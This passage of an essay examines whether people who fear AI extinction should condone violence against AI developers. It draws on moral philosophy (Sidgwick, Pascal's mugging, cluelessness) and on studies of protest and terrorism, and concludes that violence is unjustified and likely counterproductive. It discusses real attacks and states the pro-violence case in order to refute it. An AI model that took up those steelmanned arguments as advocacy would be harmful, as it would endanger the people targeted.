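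The problem also arises for attitudes like admiration. Gertken and Kiesewetter's *The right and the wrong kind of reasons* discusses an example in which a demon threatens to torture you unless you admire it. The threat doesn't make the demon any more admirable. The paper surveys five main proposals for separating the right kind of reason from the wrong kind and finds that none has won wide acceptance. Some philosophers deny that the threat is a reason to admire the demon at all. They think it's only a reason to *want* to admire the demon, or to try to, perhaps by visiting a hypnotist.

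Naik describes an example from Hampton that is closer to condoning, in which a wife condones her father-in-law's wrongs against her to keep peace in the family. Peace is a real benefit, but it doesn't make his behavior acceptable.

The same distinction rules out one reply that doomers might give, which is that people would stop listening to them if they condoned the attack. That is a reason not to be seen condoning it, and perhaps not to condone it even privately, but it isn't a reason to think the attack unacceptable. Doomers might instead reply that the attack itself will make people stop listening to them. This reply is about the attack's effects, so it is the right kind of reason if outcomes decide whether an act is acceptable. The two replies sound alike, and people who give the second should be careful not to slip into the first.

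Wanting to escape blame is a reason to avoid condoning an attack, but it's the wrong kind of reason for judging the attack unacceptable. Whatever makes the blame deserved, such as the fact that someone could have burned to death, is the right kind of reason.

### Praising an act is another act

Hieronymi points out that ordinary actions don't raise this problem. The benefits of making dinner, for example, are reasons to make dinner. Saying in public that an attack was acceptable is also an ordinary action, so its benefits and harms are reasons for and against saying it.

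Utilitarians judge acts by how much they add to overall well-being, but they have long distinguished between whether an act was good and whether we should praise it. Henry Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874, later revised) that when we praise people, we should mainly consider "not the usefulness of the quality, but the usefulness of the praise." He was discussing qualities of character, and J. J. C. Smart applied the point to particular acts. Smart imagined a man in 1938 who jumps into a river near Berchtesgaden and saves a drowning stranger, who turns out to be Hitler. The rescue has terrible results, but Smart thinks we should still praise it, because the desire to save drowning people usually does good. By the same reasoning, a utilitarian may have to condemn an act that turned out well.

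In Nadia's case, suppose the end of the dumping is worth 100. If she praises the thief, there is a 20% chance that someone copies him, and a copycat burglary would do 50 worth of harm. The expected total is then 100 − 0.2 × 50, or 90, if she praises him, and 100 if she condemns him and nobody copies him. The burglary is over, so its good result is worth 100 whatever she says and gives her no reason to choose one response over the other. The only difference between them is the expected harm of 10 from a copycat.

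Lepora and Goodin similarly conclude in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that condoning a wrong that has already happened can help sustain a practice, and so contribute to later wrongs. They judge contributions by what someone could reasonably have expected beforehand, so a person who praised a crime couldn't defend the praise just by pointing out that no copycat appeared. But if the wrong is wholly in the past, condoning it may contribute nothing. Their précis of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), says that some pardons fall short of complicity because they have no causal effect on the wrong. Kolnai's worry about accepting an ongoing wrong fits this pattern, since condoning one attack is more dangerous when others may follow.

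So premise 4 is too simple even for a utilitarian. A utilitarian who judged that an attack had the best expected outcome would have to think it acceptable, but might also have to condemn it in public.

### Esoteric morality

That will sound to critics like a license to lie, and Sidgwick more or less agreed. He thought it could be right to do, and to recommend privately, "what it would not be right to advocate openly," and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. Philosophers call this doctrine esoteric morality.

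Bernard Williams called it "Government House utilitarianism," after the residences of British colonial governors. He objected to the idea of an elite who know the real justification for a moral rule and govern people who merely follow it. He also doubted that one person could fill both roles. Someone with a settled horror of killing sees killing as horrible, and can't also regard that horror as just a useful device without weakening it.

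Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in "Secrecy in Consequentialism" (2010). They argue that if acts are right because of their results, some acts may be right only if they stay secret, since publicity can change the results. They don't think this commits anyone to colonial attitudes. A utilitarian can agree that elites who keep secrets usually serve themselves, and therefore favor openness in nearly every case.

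This reply seems to answer the charge of elitism, but it gives listeners little reason to trust the speaker. If a speaker would condemn a crime whether or not they thought it was wrong, listeners can learn very little from the condemnation about what the speaker thinks.

In practice, a utilitarian can often avoid the problem by saying more. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), Singer asked financially comfortable people to give about 5% of their income to fight extreme poverty. He told readers in the same book that his argument required much more, and that he was asking for less because a modest standard would probably raise more money.

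Nadia can say just as openly that she is glad the dumping has stopped, that the thief had no idea he would stop it, and that people shouldn't break into offices. A utilitarian could say all of this sincerely, because the burglary looked harmful on the evidence the thief had. Jill's riskier drugs were likewise a bad choice, even though one of them was the cure.

A person who condemns an act is insincere only if they think it was the best choice on the evidence at the time. A doomer would be in this position only if they judged acts purely by their expected outcomes and believed that an attack would do more good than any alternative. Such a person would be misleading the public for its own good, and people who found out would be right to stop trusting them.

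## Expected outcomes: the size of a risk and the power to change it

Premise 3 is that violence against AI developers would make doom less probable. The condoning argument depends on this premise even if only outcomes matter, and a high P(doom) does very little to support it.

An attack on an AI developer might help, by lowering the probability of doom, or backfire, by raising it. The expected change in risk is:

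(chance of backfiring × rise in risk) − (chance of helping × fall in risk)

If the expected change in risk is positive, the attack makes doom more probable on balance. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point and a 99% chance of raising it by 0.1 points. The expected change is 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 1, a rise of 0.089 points. If doom would kill all eight billion people alive, that is about seven million more expected deaths.

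This calculation doesn't use P(doom). The attack raises it by 0.089 percentage points whether it started at 10%, 50% or 90%. The starting figure matters only because it limits how far the risk can move. A risk of 10% can fall by at most 10 points and rise by at most 90. The changes in the example are far too small to reach either limit.

To reverse the result, a critic has to dispute the other numbers. If the sizes of the possible rise and fall in risk are left unchanged, the attack lowers the risk on balance only if its chance of helping is above 9%. This threshold is the same for Hinton as for Shapira. People can be almost certain of a catastrophe, as they can of rain tomorrow, without having any power to prevent it.

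Premise 2, that preventing doom outweighs almost any harm, doesn't show that an attack would do more good than harm. If the survival of humanity is twice as valuable as we thought, the expected benefit from the chance that an attack helps doubles, but so does the expected harm from the chance that it backfires, so whichever was larger before is still larger.

P(doom) can matter indirectly, because a person's reasons for a high estimate also affect what they should expect an attack to achieve. Someone who expects doom because one company is uniquely reckless might think that stopping that company would make a big difference. Most prominent doomers are much closer to the view that doom is likely because many companies and countries are racing to build the same thing, which implies that stopping one company would make very little difference.

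### Why stopping one person or company changes little

In *Only law can prevent extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody in AI is so important that violence against them would save the world. He relies mainly on replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same work if one person or firm stopped. Yudkowsky thinks Google would fire and replace Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, if he decided AI was too dangerous and tried to shut the lab down. If Google's founders closed all of its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it would have used. And if a researcher who was about to make the next advance died, someone else would make a different one a few months later.

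Replaceability comes in degrees, so this shows that the effect would be small, not zero. Suppose a firm does 20% of the world's advanced AI research and others would take over nine-tenths of its work. Without the firm, the world would have 2% less of this research.

Yudkowsky also argues that stopping part of the research doesn't save a matching share of lives. If 5% of AI research stopped today, he says, "We end up 100% dead after slightly more time." The extra time would be less than 5%, because research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. For example, if its speed rises with the square root of that number, having 5% fewer researchers would delay a breakthrough from 60 months away to 61.6, or by about seven weeks. This assumes nobody replaces the people who stopped.

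He contrasts this with campaigns in which partial success does some good. Stopping one coal-fired power plant keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air, even if all the others stay open. A superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, so he thinks a ban has to work everywhere to accomplish anything.

Taken at face value, this argument would also count against the campaign for a treaty that Yudkowsky wants, since one letter to a senator won't stop superintelligence either. A commenter on his essay objects that local efforts can add up and make it easier for other places to follow. Another says the essay relies too heavily on the claim that violence doesn't help at all, when the more defensible claim is that it has a lower expected value than nonviolence.

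I think Yudkowsky's argument survives in a different form, in which small efforts matter because they make a worldwide ban more or less likely.

In an example he gives, politicians asked him about a proposed national ban on new datacenters, and he told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a datacenter in another country. They later added limits on exporting chips to countries without similar rules. His remark probably raised the odds of a global ban, though it can't have changed them by much. He expects violence to lower those odds, because it would scare and offend people whose support the ban needs.

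AI researchers often excuse their work by saying that others would do it if they quit, and Yudkowsky agrees that others would. But a person can be complicit even if their own contribution makes little difference, as Kutz's Dresden case suggests. So a doomer can consistently blame AI developers for their part in a dangerous project and also think that attacking any one of them would achieve nothing.

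### Killing puppies to cure cancer

Yudkowsky compares the condoning argument to asking how sure parents must be that their child has terminal cancer before they start killing puppies. It doesn't matter whether they are 10% or 99.9% sure, because "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer." He thinks people assume that such a terrible act must at least be effective, and that only morals hold desperate people back from it.

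A commenter complained that this doesn't represent how an attacker would think, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while the head of an AI company does have something to do with AI. The commenter suggested replacing the puppies with something people associate with cancer, such as smokers.

That correction seems fair. The analogy shows that being certain of a danger is no evidence that a particular remedy works, but it can't show that this remedy fails. Yudkowsky needs the argument from replaceability to establish the second point. A closer comparison, combining the two, would be a parent who attacks a tobacco seller. Tobacco does cause cancer, but the customers would buy their cigarettes elsewhere and the child would be just as ill.

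### How violence might raise the risk

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that violence would increase the risk, not just fail to reduce it. Part of its argument is that violence is unlikely to help, because AI development involves thousands of researchers on several continents, and governments and investors badly want it to continue.

Most of its reasons concern ways violence could backfire. Leaders who feared for their lives might hurry to deploy AI, hoping a technological lead would make them safe. Companies might cite security as a reason to cancel outside audits and drop whistleblower protections. Their employees would unite behind them, and anyone who raised safety concerns might look like a threat. Cautious researchers might avoid a field associated with terrorism and leave it to those more comfortable with risk. China's government,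 which doesn't tolerate violence by private groups, would probably stop dealing with the movement, and a global agreement without China would be worth much less. Opponents could even stage an attack and blame it on people worried about AI.

The post lists well over a dozen of these effects, but most of them depend on officials and the public blaming a whole movement for what one person did. They therefore aren't all independent evidence, and without that blame many of them would disappear. One commenter expects any violent faction to set itself apart from the mainstream, and thinks radical environmentalists have done little harm to ordinary climate campaigners.

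The reaction in April 2026 to the attack on Altman's home suggests that setting oneself apart from an attacker isn't so easy. PauseAI and StopAI both disowned the attack, but within days critics still blamed doomers in general. This supports the first step of the post's argument, but it doesn't show that the blame changed any policy.

Another commenter warned that people who favor violence are unlikely to correct the post's mistakes, so the lack of a good rebuttal is weak evidence that the post is right. The post's author agreed, and said that two AI systems had checked the argument. One had suggested also making the best case for violence, but the author declined for fear that someone would quote it out of context. That was probably sensible, but it's a reason to be less confident in the list.

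Yudkowsky also takes his opponents' taunts as evidence that violence wouldn't slow AI down. If they expected it to, he argues, they would be afraid of it and wouldn't goad doomers into it. This is weak evidence at best, because people taunt each other for many reasons, including fun. According to a commenter, one of the posts he quoted was a joke making the same point as his essay.

A doomer can reject violence without accepting every item on the list. If an attack has a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point and otherwise backfires, the backfire only has to raise the risk by about 0.01 percentage points to cancel the expected benefit.

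### Buying time

Delaying AI development might be valuable even without stopping it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay says that if Google's AI lab shut down, the world might gain months in which to pass global legislation or learn how to make AI safe. The commenter is defending local efforts in general, but someone could make the same case for violence.

But extra time only helps if the world gets ready before superintelligence arrives. Suppose superintelligence is 60 months away and an effective treaty is 62 months away, so the treaty will come two months too late. If an attack delays superintelligence by one month and the treaty by six, superintelligence is 61 months away and the treaty 68, so the treaty will come seven months too late. Another commenter similarly argues that some local efforts help to build a coalition for global action, while others, including political violence, make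 it harder to build one.

Extra time is also valuable for its own sake. If eight billion people each live one month longer, they gain more than 650 million years of life in total. Anyone who judges acts by their outcomes has to count this gain, even if they are certain that doom will follow. So Yudkowsky is too quick to treat "slightly more time" as almost worthless.

But the extra month isn't guaranteed either. If frightened executives sped up, an attack would bring doom closer, and people would lose time instead of gaining it. A doomer therefore has to repeat the original calculation in months instead of percentage points, weighing the chance of hastening doom against the chance of delaying it. Being nearly certain that doom is coming doesn't help them work out which chance is larger.

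### Having nothing to lose

People in desperate situations can sensibly take extreme risks. Suppose a patient has a 2% chance of surviving an illness, and a surgeon offers an operation that cures 5% of patients and kills the rest. The patient should probably accept, because the operation improves the chance of survival. A patient with a 50% chance of recovering without the operation should refuse it.

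The size of the risk matters a great deal in this kind of gamble. If success would remove all the risk and failure would make death certain, the gamble is worth taking whenever its chance of success is higher than the chance of surviving without it. For someone with a P(doom) of 98%, that threshold is 2%. I suspect the condoning argument sounds convincing because it treats doomers like the first patient.

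Unlike the operation, an attack on an AI developer would leave nearly all of the risk in place even if it achieved everything the attacker hoped for, because the other companies would still be there. The doomer would be endangering the 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe with an act that could barely reduce the 98% chance of it.

That 2% is worth protecting. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* points out that matters can always get worse. If the risk rises from 98% to 99%, humanity's chance of survival halves, and expected deaths increase by 80 million, as many as in a rise from 50% to 51%. Only a person whose P(doom) was exactly 100% would have nothing to lose, and they would also have nothing to gain from violence, because no act could lower the risk.

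The source of the remaining hope also matters. A doomer who puts the risk at 98% might think that half of the remaining 2% depends on an international treaty, and the rest on AI companies becoming more careful or the problem proving easier than it looks. If an attack cut the treaty's chances by a tenth, it would raise the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the same rise as in the first example. Violence seems much more likely to ruin these chances than to create new ones.

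The post adds that violence might raise the chance of outcomes worse than extinction, if people begin to coerce their opponents with threats about what future AI will let them do. This is very speculative. But if such outcomes are possible at all, even someone certain of extinction could make things worse by resorting to violence.

### Any chance at all

A critic could weaken premise 3 and argue that, with all of humanity at stake, any chance that violence would help might be enough.

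Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) shows where this reasoning can lead. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. In exchange, he promises to return the next day and give Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days. If Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is telling the truth at one in ten quadrillion, the expected reward is 100 happy days, so he should apparently hand over the wallet. If Pascal were more skeptical, the mugger could promise a larger reward.

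Philosophers call the general view behind this reasoning "fanaticism". Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines it as the claim that for any guaranteed benefit, and any probability above zero, there is some prize large enough that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than the guarantee. In his example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into a strange form of matter that might one day support infinitely many blissful lives. A fanatic would fund the research even if its chance of success were one in 10¹⁰⁰. The critic needs the version of the view that applies to disasters, which Russell (2021) states in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*. This version favors significant sacrifices to make an extreme disaster ever so slightly less likely.

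Fanaticism is hard to reject, even if it seems absurd. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability only 0.1% lower, and so on. Each swap seems worth making. But after 50,000 swaps, the ticket would give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

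Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has to accept one of three unattractive conclusions. A reckless theory favors giving up any sure thing for a minuscule chance of something good enough. A timid theory sometimes refuses a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny increase in risk. In a *Summary* of their paper, Francis illustrates timidity with someone who stays home and runs out of toilet paper because a car might kill them on the way to the shops. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Wilkinson thinks we should accept recklessness, also called fanaticism, because the alternatives are so bad. Some of them, for example, make the right choice today depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

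The critic's argument fails even if fanaticism is true. Wilkinson's donor weighs a tiny chance of an enormous gain against one life, with no matching chance of an enormous loss. An attack, however, could either prevent extinction or cause it, and a fanatic has to count both chances, however small. Suppose the chance of preventing extinction is one in a trillion and the chance of causing it is two in a trillion. The expected loss is then twice the expected gain, and it remains so even if the future turns out to be a trillion times more valuable than anyone thought.

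Pascal could have given the mugger the same reply. Perhaps the mugger has magic powers but despises people who give in, and will take away a thousand quadrillion happy days from anyone who hands over a wallet. Until Pascal has some reason to think this is less likely than the promised reward, the size of the promise gives him no reason to hand over his wallet.

Some philosophers would avoid fanaticism by ignoring probabilities below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas object that a chance just above the threshold can still outweigh any sure thing. Ignoring tiny chances wouldn't support the critic's argument anyway, because we would also have to ignore a tiny chance that violence will help.

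Enormous stakes do make nearly every other consideration negligible. If an attack changed the risk of extinction by even a billionth of a percentage point, the expected effect on a sufficiently valuable future would outweigh the injuries to its victims. A fanatic's verdict on violence would then depend entirely on whether the attack raised or lowered the risk, and it's hard to see how anyone could know that when the risk changes so slightly.

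### When nobody can tell which way the effect goes

This difficulty is a case of what philosophers call cluelessness. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, separates a simple version of the problem from a complex one.

In the simple version, someone helps an old lady across the road. This slightly changes when other people get home, and therefore which children they conceive, and one of those children's descendants might be a murderous dictator. But not helping her could just as easily lead to such a dictator. Greaves thinks we should give these two possibilities the same probability, so they cancel out when we calculate expected value, and we can decide by the effects we can foresee.

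If the effects of violence on extinction were like this, they would cancel out too. The foreseeable effects, including people burned or killed, would remain and would count decisively against violence.

The complex version arises when we have real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel. Violence against AI developers is arguably a complex case, since a critic can point to possible delay and a doomer to possible backlash.

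Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in this position should have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. She considers several rules for choosing, the most liberal of which permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value on *every* set of probabilities in the range. This is a problem for a doomer whose only objection to violence is that nobody knows whether it would help. If violence has a higher expected value than doing nothing on some sets of probabilities and a lower one on others, the liberal rule permits both, and a person who judged acts only by outcomes would have to treat violence as acceptable.

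A doomer is in a much stronger position if some alternative beats violence throughout the range. This table gives invented figures for two sets of probabilities, one relatively favorable to violence and one unfavorable. Each figure is the expected change in the risk of doom, in percentage points, so lower is better.

| | Favorable to violence | Unfavorable to violence |
|---|---|---|
| Violence alone | −0.01 | +0.30 |
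| Lawful campaigning alone | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Both | −0.04 | +0.30 |

Lawful campaigning alone is the best option in both columns, so even the liberal rule forbids the other two. The doomer doesn't have to know whether violence would raise or lower the risk.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a 2019 reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she thinks.

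If *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) is right, though, the problem also applies to ordinary acts such as helping an old lady across the road, so it gives nobody a special reason to condone violence.

The critic's best remaining option is to dispute the last row of the table. In the favorable column, violence directly lowers the risk by 0.01 points but reduces the campaign's effect by 0.02 points, so doing both is worse than campaigning alone. If violence reduced the campaign's effect by less than 0.01 points, doing both would be better than campaigning alone in that column, and the liberal rule would permit it. A doomer who relies on expected outcomes therefore has to maintain that violence would reduce the effect of lawful efforts by more than it lowered the risk directly, even on the most favorable probabilities the evidence allows.

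## What studies of political violence have found

In *Only law can prevent extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that violence fails and says statistics show that movements with nonviolent doctrines get what they want more often, especially in countries with functioning police. He doesn't name any studies, and several commenters asked which statistics he meant. Most of the research supports his view, but the evidence is weaker than he makes it sound, especially on whether violence damages lawful campaigns for the same cause.

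### Campaigns against governments

The best-known research is by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, whose work members of StopAI liked to cite. In their article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. In their book of the same name, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) also concluded that nonviolent campaigns had been more than twice as effective. Corrected tables were added to their website in April 2026, and this comparison is still listed there as the main result.

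Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the data to 2019, with 628 campaigns. All of them were mass movements trying to remove a national government or win independence. A campaign counts as a success if it achieved this within a year of its peak, and achieved it because of the campaign. Of the 565 campaigns that had ended, these shares succeeded or failed:

| Outcome | Nonviolent | Violent |
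|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Both violent and nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often recently. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded. Chenoweth describes this as a 4-to-1 advantage for nonviolence, up from 2-to-1, but the gap has stayed at roughly 25 percentage points.

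Chenoweth thinks nonviolent campaigns win mainly because they are bigger and more varied. More people are willing to join a march than an armed group, and a large crowd is more likely to include the relatives, customers and colleagues of people the government depends on. Soldiers then refuse to shoot, or business owners start backing the protesters. If something similar applies to AI, researchers, investors and officials are the people whose defection would matter most, and firebombing an executive's home seems unlikely to win them over.

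These figures don't prove that nonviolence causes success, because movements choose their own tactics. Suppose tactics make no difference. A hundred campaigns face weak governments and each has a 60% chance of success, while another hundred face strong governments and each has a 20% chance. If 80 of the campaigns against weak governments stay peaceful, but only 20 of those against strong governments do, then 52% of the peaceful campaigns and 28% of the violent ones will succeed, which are nearly the same rates Stephan and Chenoweth found.

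Chenoweth answers that nonviolent campaigns still do much better after researchers account for the type of government, its repression and its military strength. The simplest version of the objection is therefore probably wrong. But researchers can only adjust for what they have measured, and a movement's leaders often know things that aren't in the data, such as how popular they are or whether their followers will obey them.

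Other critics dispute how Chenoweth and Stephan sorted the campaigns. Alexei Anisin's "Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance" (2020) argues that the data leave out relevant cases and that many supposedly nonviolent campaigns included rioting. He thinks the record of strict nonviolence looks much less impressive once these campaigns are counted separately. *Molotov Cocktails to Mass Marches* (Case, 2021) similarly criticizes the division into violent and nonviolent, and says there is less evidence than people assume that violent protest drives peaceful protesters away. *Violence, What is It Good for?* (Onursal, Hobbs and Wright, 2023) goes further, arguing that repeated waves of riots can wear down a government's resources and its will to resist.

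Chenoweth has accepted part of this. Chenoweth (2023) reviewed the research in *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* and concluded that organized armed violence seems to reduce a mostly peaceful movement's chances of success, while the effects of unarmed collective violence are more ambiguous.

This weakens the claim that violence always fails, but it gives little support to the argument for condoning violence, because the disputed cases involve large crowds confronting their own government. An attack by one or two people has neither the numbers that Chenoweth credits for success nor the repeated mass unrest that Onursal and colleagues describe.

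### Terrorist groups

Terrorism is closer to what critics of doomers have in mind. In "Why Terrorism Does Not Work" (2006), Max Abrahms examined groups that the US government had designated as foreign terrorist organizations and found that they rarely achieved their stated political aims. He argues that this is because people judge a group's aims by the effects of its attacks. They see death and fear, conclude that the group wants to destroy their society, and see no point in making concessions.

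This could easily happen to doomers. Someone who attacks an AI developer might want only a treaty, but the public would probably remember the attack and assume that the attacker hated technology or rich people.

In *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), Seth Jones and Martin Libicki found that most terrorist groups that ended either joined ordinary politics or fell apart after police and intelligence agencies arrested or killed important members. Few ended because they had won. A group that joins politics may still get some of what it wanted in return for giving up violence. But Jones and Libicki found that groups with narrow aims were more likely to do this, and a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence is a broad aim.

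Terrorist groups tend to be weak and to want things that governments are very reluctant to give, so the groups in both studies might have failed whatever they did. Virginia Page Fortna's "Do Terrorists Win?" (2015) partly addresses this problem by comparing rebel groups that used terrorism in civil wars with rebel groups that didn't. The groups that used it were less likely to win or to get a negotiated settlement, although their wars lasted longer. Terrorism may therefore help a group survive while making its political goals harder to reach. It's still possible that rebels resort to terrorism because they are already losing, but Fortna's comparison is much fairer than one between terrorists and everyone else.

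Success is hard to define in this research. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that many former members of the Weather Underground, the group Alioto had held up as a warning, went on to get sought-after university jobs. That shows their careers recovered, but not that the group achieved its goals. The commenter also mentioned the American and Russian revolutions, which clearly put the revolutionaries in power. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky had limited his claim to states with functioning police, which the eighteenth-century colonies and the Russia of 1917 arguably lacked.

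The best contrary evidence comes from Israel. In "Does Terrorism Work?" (2010), Eric Gould and Esteban Klor compared Israeli districts that had suffered different numbers of attacks. They found that attacks made local people more willing to give up territory to the Palestinians, though beyond a certain point further attacks made them less willing. The attacks also made people more likely to vote for right-wing parties, but those parties were becoming more open to concessions.

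Gould and Klor's study is careful, and anyone who says that terrorism never changes minds has to account for it. But it measured willingness to give up territory rather than actual concessions. Gould and Klor also say that they didn't test whether terrorism works better than nonviolent methods, and the argument for condoning violence holds only if violence is the best option available. The case also differs from AI because the Israeli government could have granted the territory by itself, while no single government or company can end the race to build superintelligence.

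### What protests do to voters

Researchers have also studied how reading about violence affects people. In a typical experiment, volunteers read a news story about either a peaceful or a violent protest, then say how much they support the protesters' cause. Orazani and colleagues combined many such experiments in a 2021 meta-analysis. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, they found that peaceful protest raised support by 0.25 standard deviations, a small but clearly positive effect. The estimated effect of violent protest was −0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12.

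The average effect of violence in these experiments is close to zero and might be slightly positive, so they don't show that violence backfires. They suggest that violence is less effective than peaceful protest, because even the top of that interval is only about half the benefit of a peaceful protest.

In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the theory that violence makes a group look unreasonable, so that people identify with it less and then support it less. They gave 800 people an account based on clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist protesters. The results fitted the theory for the anti-racists, whose violence also increased support for the white nationalists. Violence by the white nationalists made less difference, because people already considered them unreasonable. If this applies to AI, violence would lose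 doomers more support the more reasonable the public currently thinks they are.

People's answers in an experiment may not match how they vote, so some researchers use rainfall to estimate how protests affect actual votes. Protests tend to shrink or get canceled when it rains, and unexpected rain falls on a town regardless of its politics. If places where it rained on the day of a protest later voted differently from places that stayed dry, the protest probably caused the difference.

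Omar Wasow used this method in "Agenda Seeding" (2020) to study the riots that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. in April 1968. He found that the riots moved white voters away from the Democrats, the party more closely associated with civil rights, in that year's presidential election. He also found that peaceful civil rights protests had helped the cause, but he didn't use rainfall for that finding.

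In *Do Protests Work?*, Michael Dickens (2025) reviewed research of this kind and rated Wasow's evidence on violent protests as medium quality and his evidence on peaceful ones as low quality. Dickens thinks the rainfall method can work well. In a study of the conservative Tea Party protests of 2009, rain on the day cut the Republicans' later share of the vote by about one percentage point. The researchers repeated the test using rain on 627 other dates, and almost all showed a smaller effect.

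The method can also go wrong. In a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, rain seemed to predict votes even in periods before most of the protests happened. The researchers used nine periods as a check, and six gave statistically significant results when almost none should have. Dickens left that study out of his average.

He also averaged violent and peaceful protests together. The benefit from peaceful protests alone is about 1.6 percentage points of support or votes. Including the riots Wasow studied lowers it to about 1.1, which is no longer statistically significant. The case for protest therefore depends on treating violent protests separately, which he admits is a more complicated theory than "protests work." He also discloses that he has donated to PauseAI's American branch and would prefer to find that protests work.

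Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands reached a different result in a 2019 article on the 1992 Los Angeles riot, which broke out after a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten Rodney King. They compared votes on local ballot measures before and after the riot and found that support for spending on public schools rose, partly because more people registered to vote. Scientific American's *The Problem with Protesting Violence with Violence* reports that a historian recommended this study and also pointed to the British suffragettes as evidence that violent protest can work.

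Wasow's findings and those of Enos and colleagues may both be right, because they measured different things. A riot could frighten voters across the country and still persuade people who live nearby to spend more on their neighbors. For doomers, the national effect seems more relevant. They want laws and treaties, which depend on politicians who answer to the whole country, so local sympathy would not be enough.

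### The radical flank effect

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that a movement can mostly avoid losing sympathy if it has a large official wing that disavows violence. Social scientists study this possibility as the radical flank effect, or how a movement's radicals affect the success of its moderates.

Radicals could help a movement if they make its moderates look reasonable by comparison. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) list four ways radicals could hurt it. They can provoke a crackdown on everyone, put people off taking part, discredit all the government's opponents, and alienate outsiders who might have helped.

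Some evidence supports the positive effect. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) describes a study by Ostarek and colleagues of Just Stop Oil, a British group known for disruptive climate protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7% after a major wave of those protests. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) similarly found in experiments that people who read about a movement with a radical faction became more supportive of its moderate faction.

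A critic could use these results to dispute the doomers' claim that violence would damage lawful campaigning. If an attack made PauseAI look sensible, the attack and the campaign together might achieve more than the campaign alone. However, Just Stop Oil's protests were disruptive but nonviolent. If a movement benefits from a more radical wing, people who block roads can provide one without anyone condoning a firebombing. The three-point rise between the two polls could also have other causes, and Climate Emergency Fund pays for climate protests, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

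Greater support for moderates doesn't necessarily get their policies adopted. Commons Library's *Disruptive Protest Tactics* describes an "activist's dilemma," in which disruption wins attention but can also polarize opinion and backfire.

Chenoweth and Schock studied how mostly nonviolent campaigns fared when an armed group was fighting for the same cause, and found no general benefit to the campaigns. Campaigns with an armed group alongside them tended to have lower public participation, and those with lower participation were more likely to fail. This is probably the evidence most relevant to the doomers' position, because it concerns violence alongside a peaceful campaign. It has the same weakness as the campaign data, since armed groups may form where peaceful campaigns were already struggling.

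The positive effect also depends on the public telling the radicals and the moderates apart, and many critics of doomers didn't do that after the attack on Altman's home.

### Abortion clinics

Few studies bear directly on replaceability, Yudkowsky's point that others would take over the work of any person or company that stopped. One that does is "Aftershocks" (2011), in which Mireille Jacobson and Heather Royer found that abortion services fell in the affected areas after extreme violence against abortion providers in the United States. The overall effect was much smaller once they accounted for the many women who traveled elsewhere.

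A doomer would expect even more displacement in AI than in abortion, because a company in one country can use a discovery made in another within days, while a patient has to spend money and time getting to a clinic. An opponent of abortion might also count every abortion prevented as a success, whereas a doomer gains little from partial success.

Violence by a few people can also make life harder for a movement's peaceful members. In 1994, after the murder of a doctor, Congress passed the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act, which made it a federal crime to use force against people entering clinics or physically obstruct them. Protesters who had only ever sat in front of a clinic's door then faced federal penalties. Killings had helped the law pass, although Congress was also responding to the blockades themselves.

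### How sure anyone should be

The commenter who summarized the meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues had reviewed the research on protests a few months earlier, and gave these levels of confidence:

- 90% that peaceful protests work
- 80% that violent protests don't work
- 40% that violent protests backfire

If protests that don't work include those that backfire, this leaves a 40% chance that violent protests have little effect and a 20% chance that they help. These odds count against premise 3, but they fall far short of proving that violence can't work.

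The commenter also said that the research is too crude to show whether a partly violent movement would do better or worse without the violence. The commenter guessed that the purely nonviolent movement would do better, but said there was no decent direct evidence. This is a problem for doomers who rely only on expected outcomes, because that is the comparison they most need.

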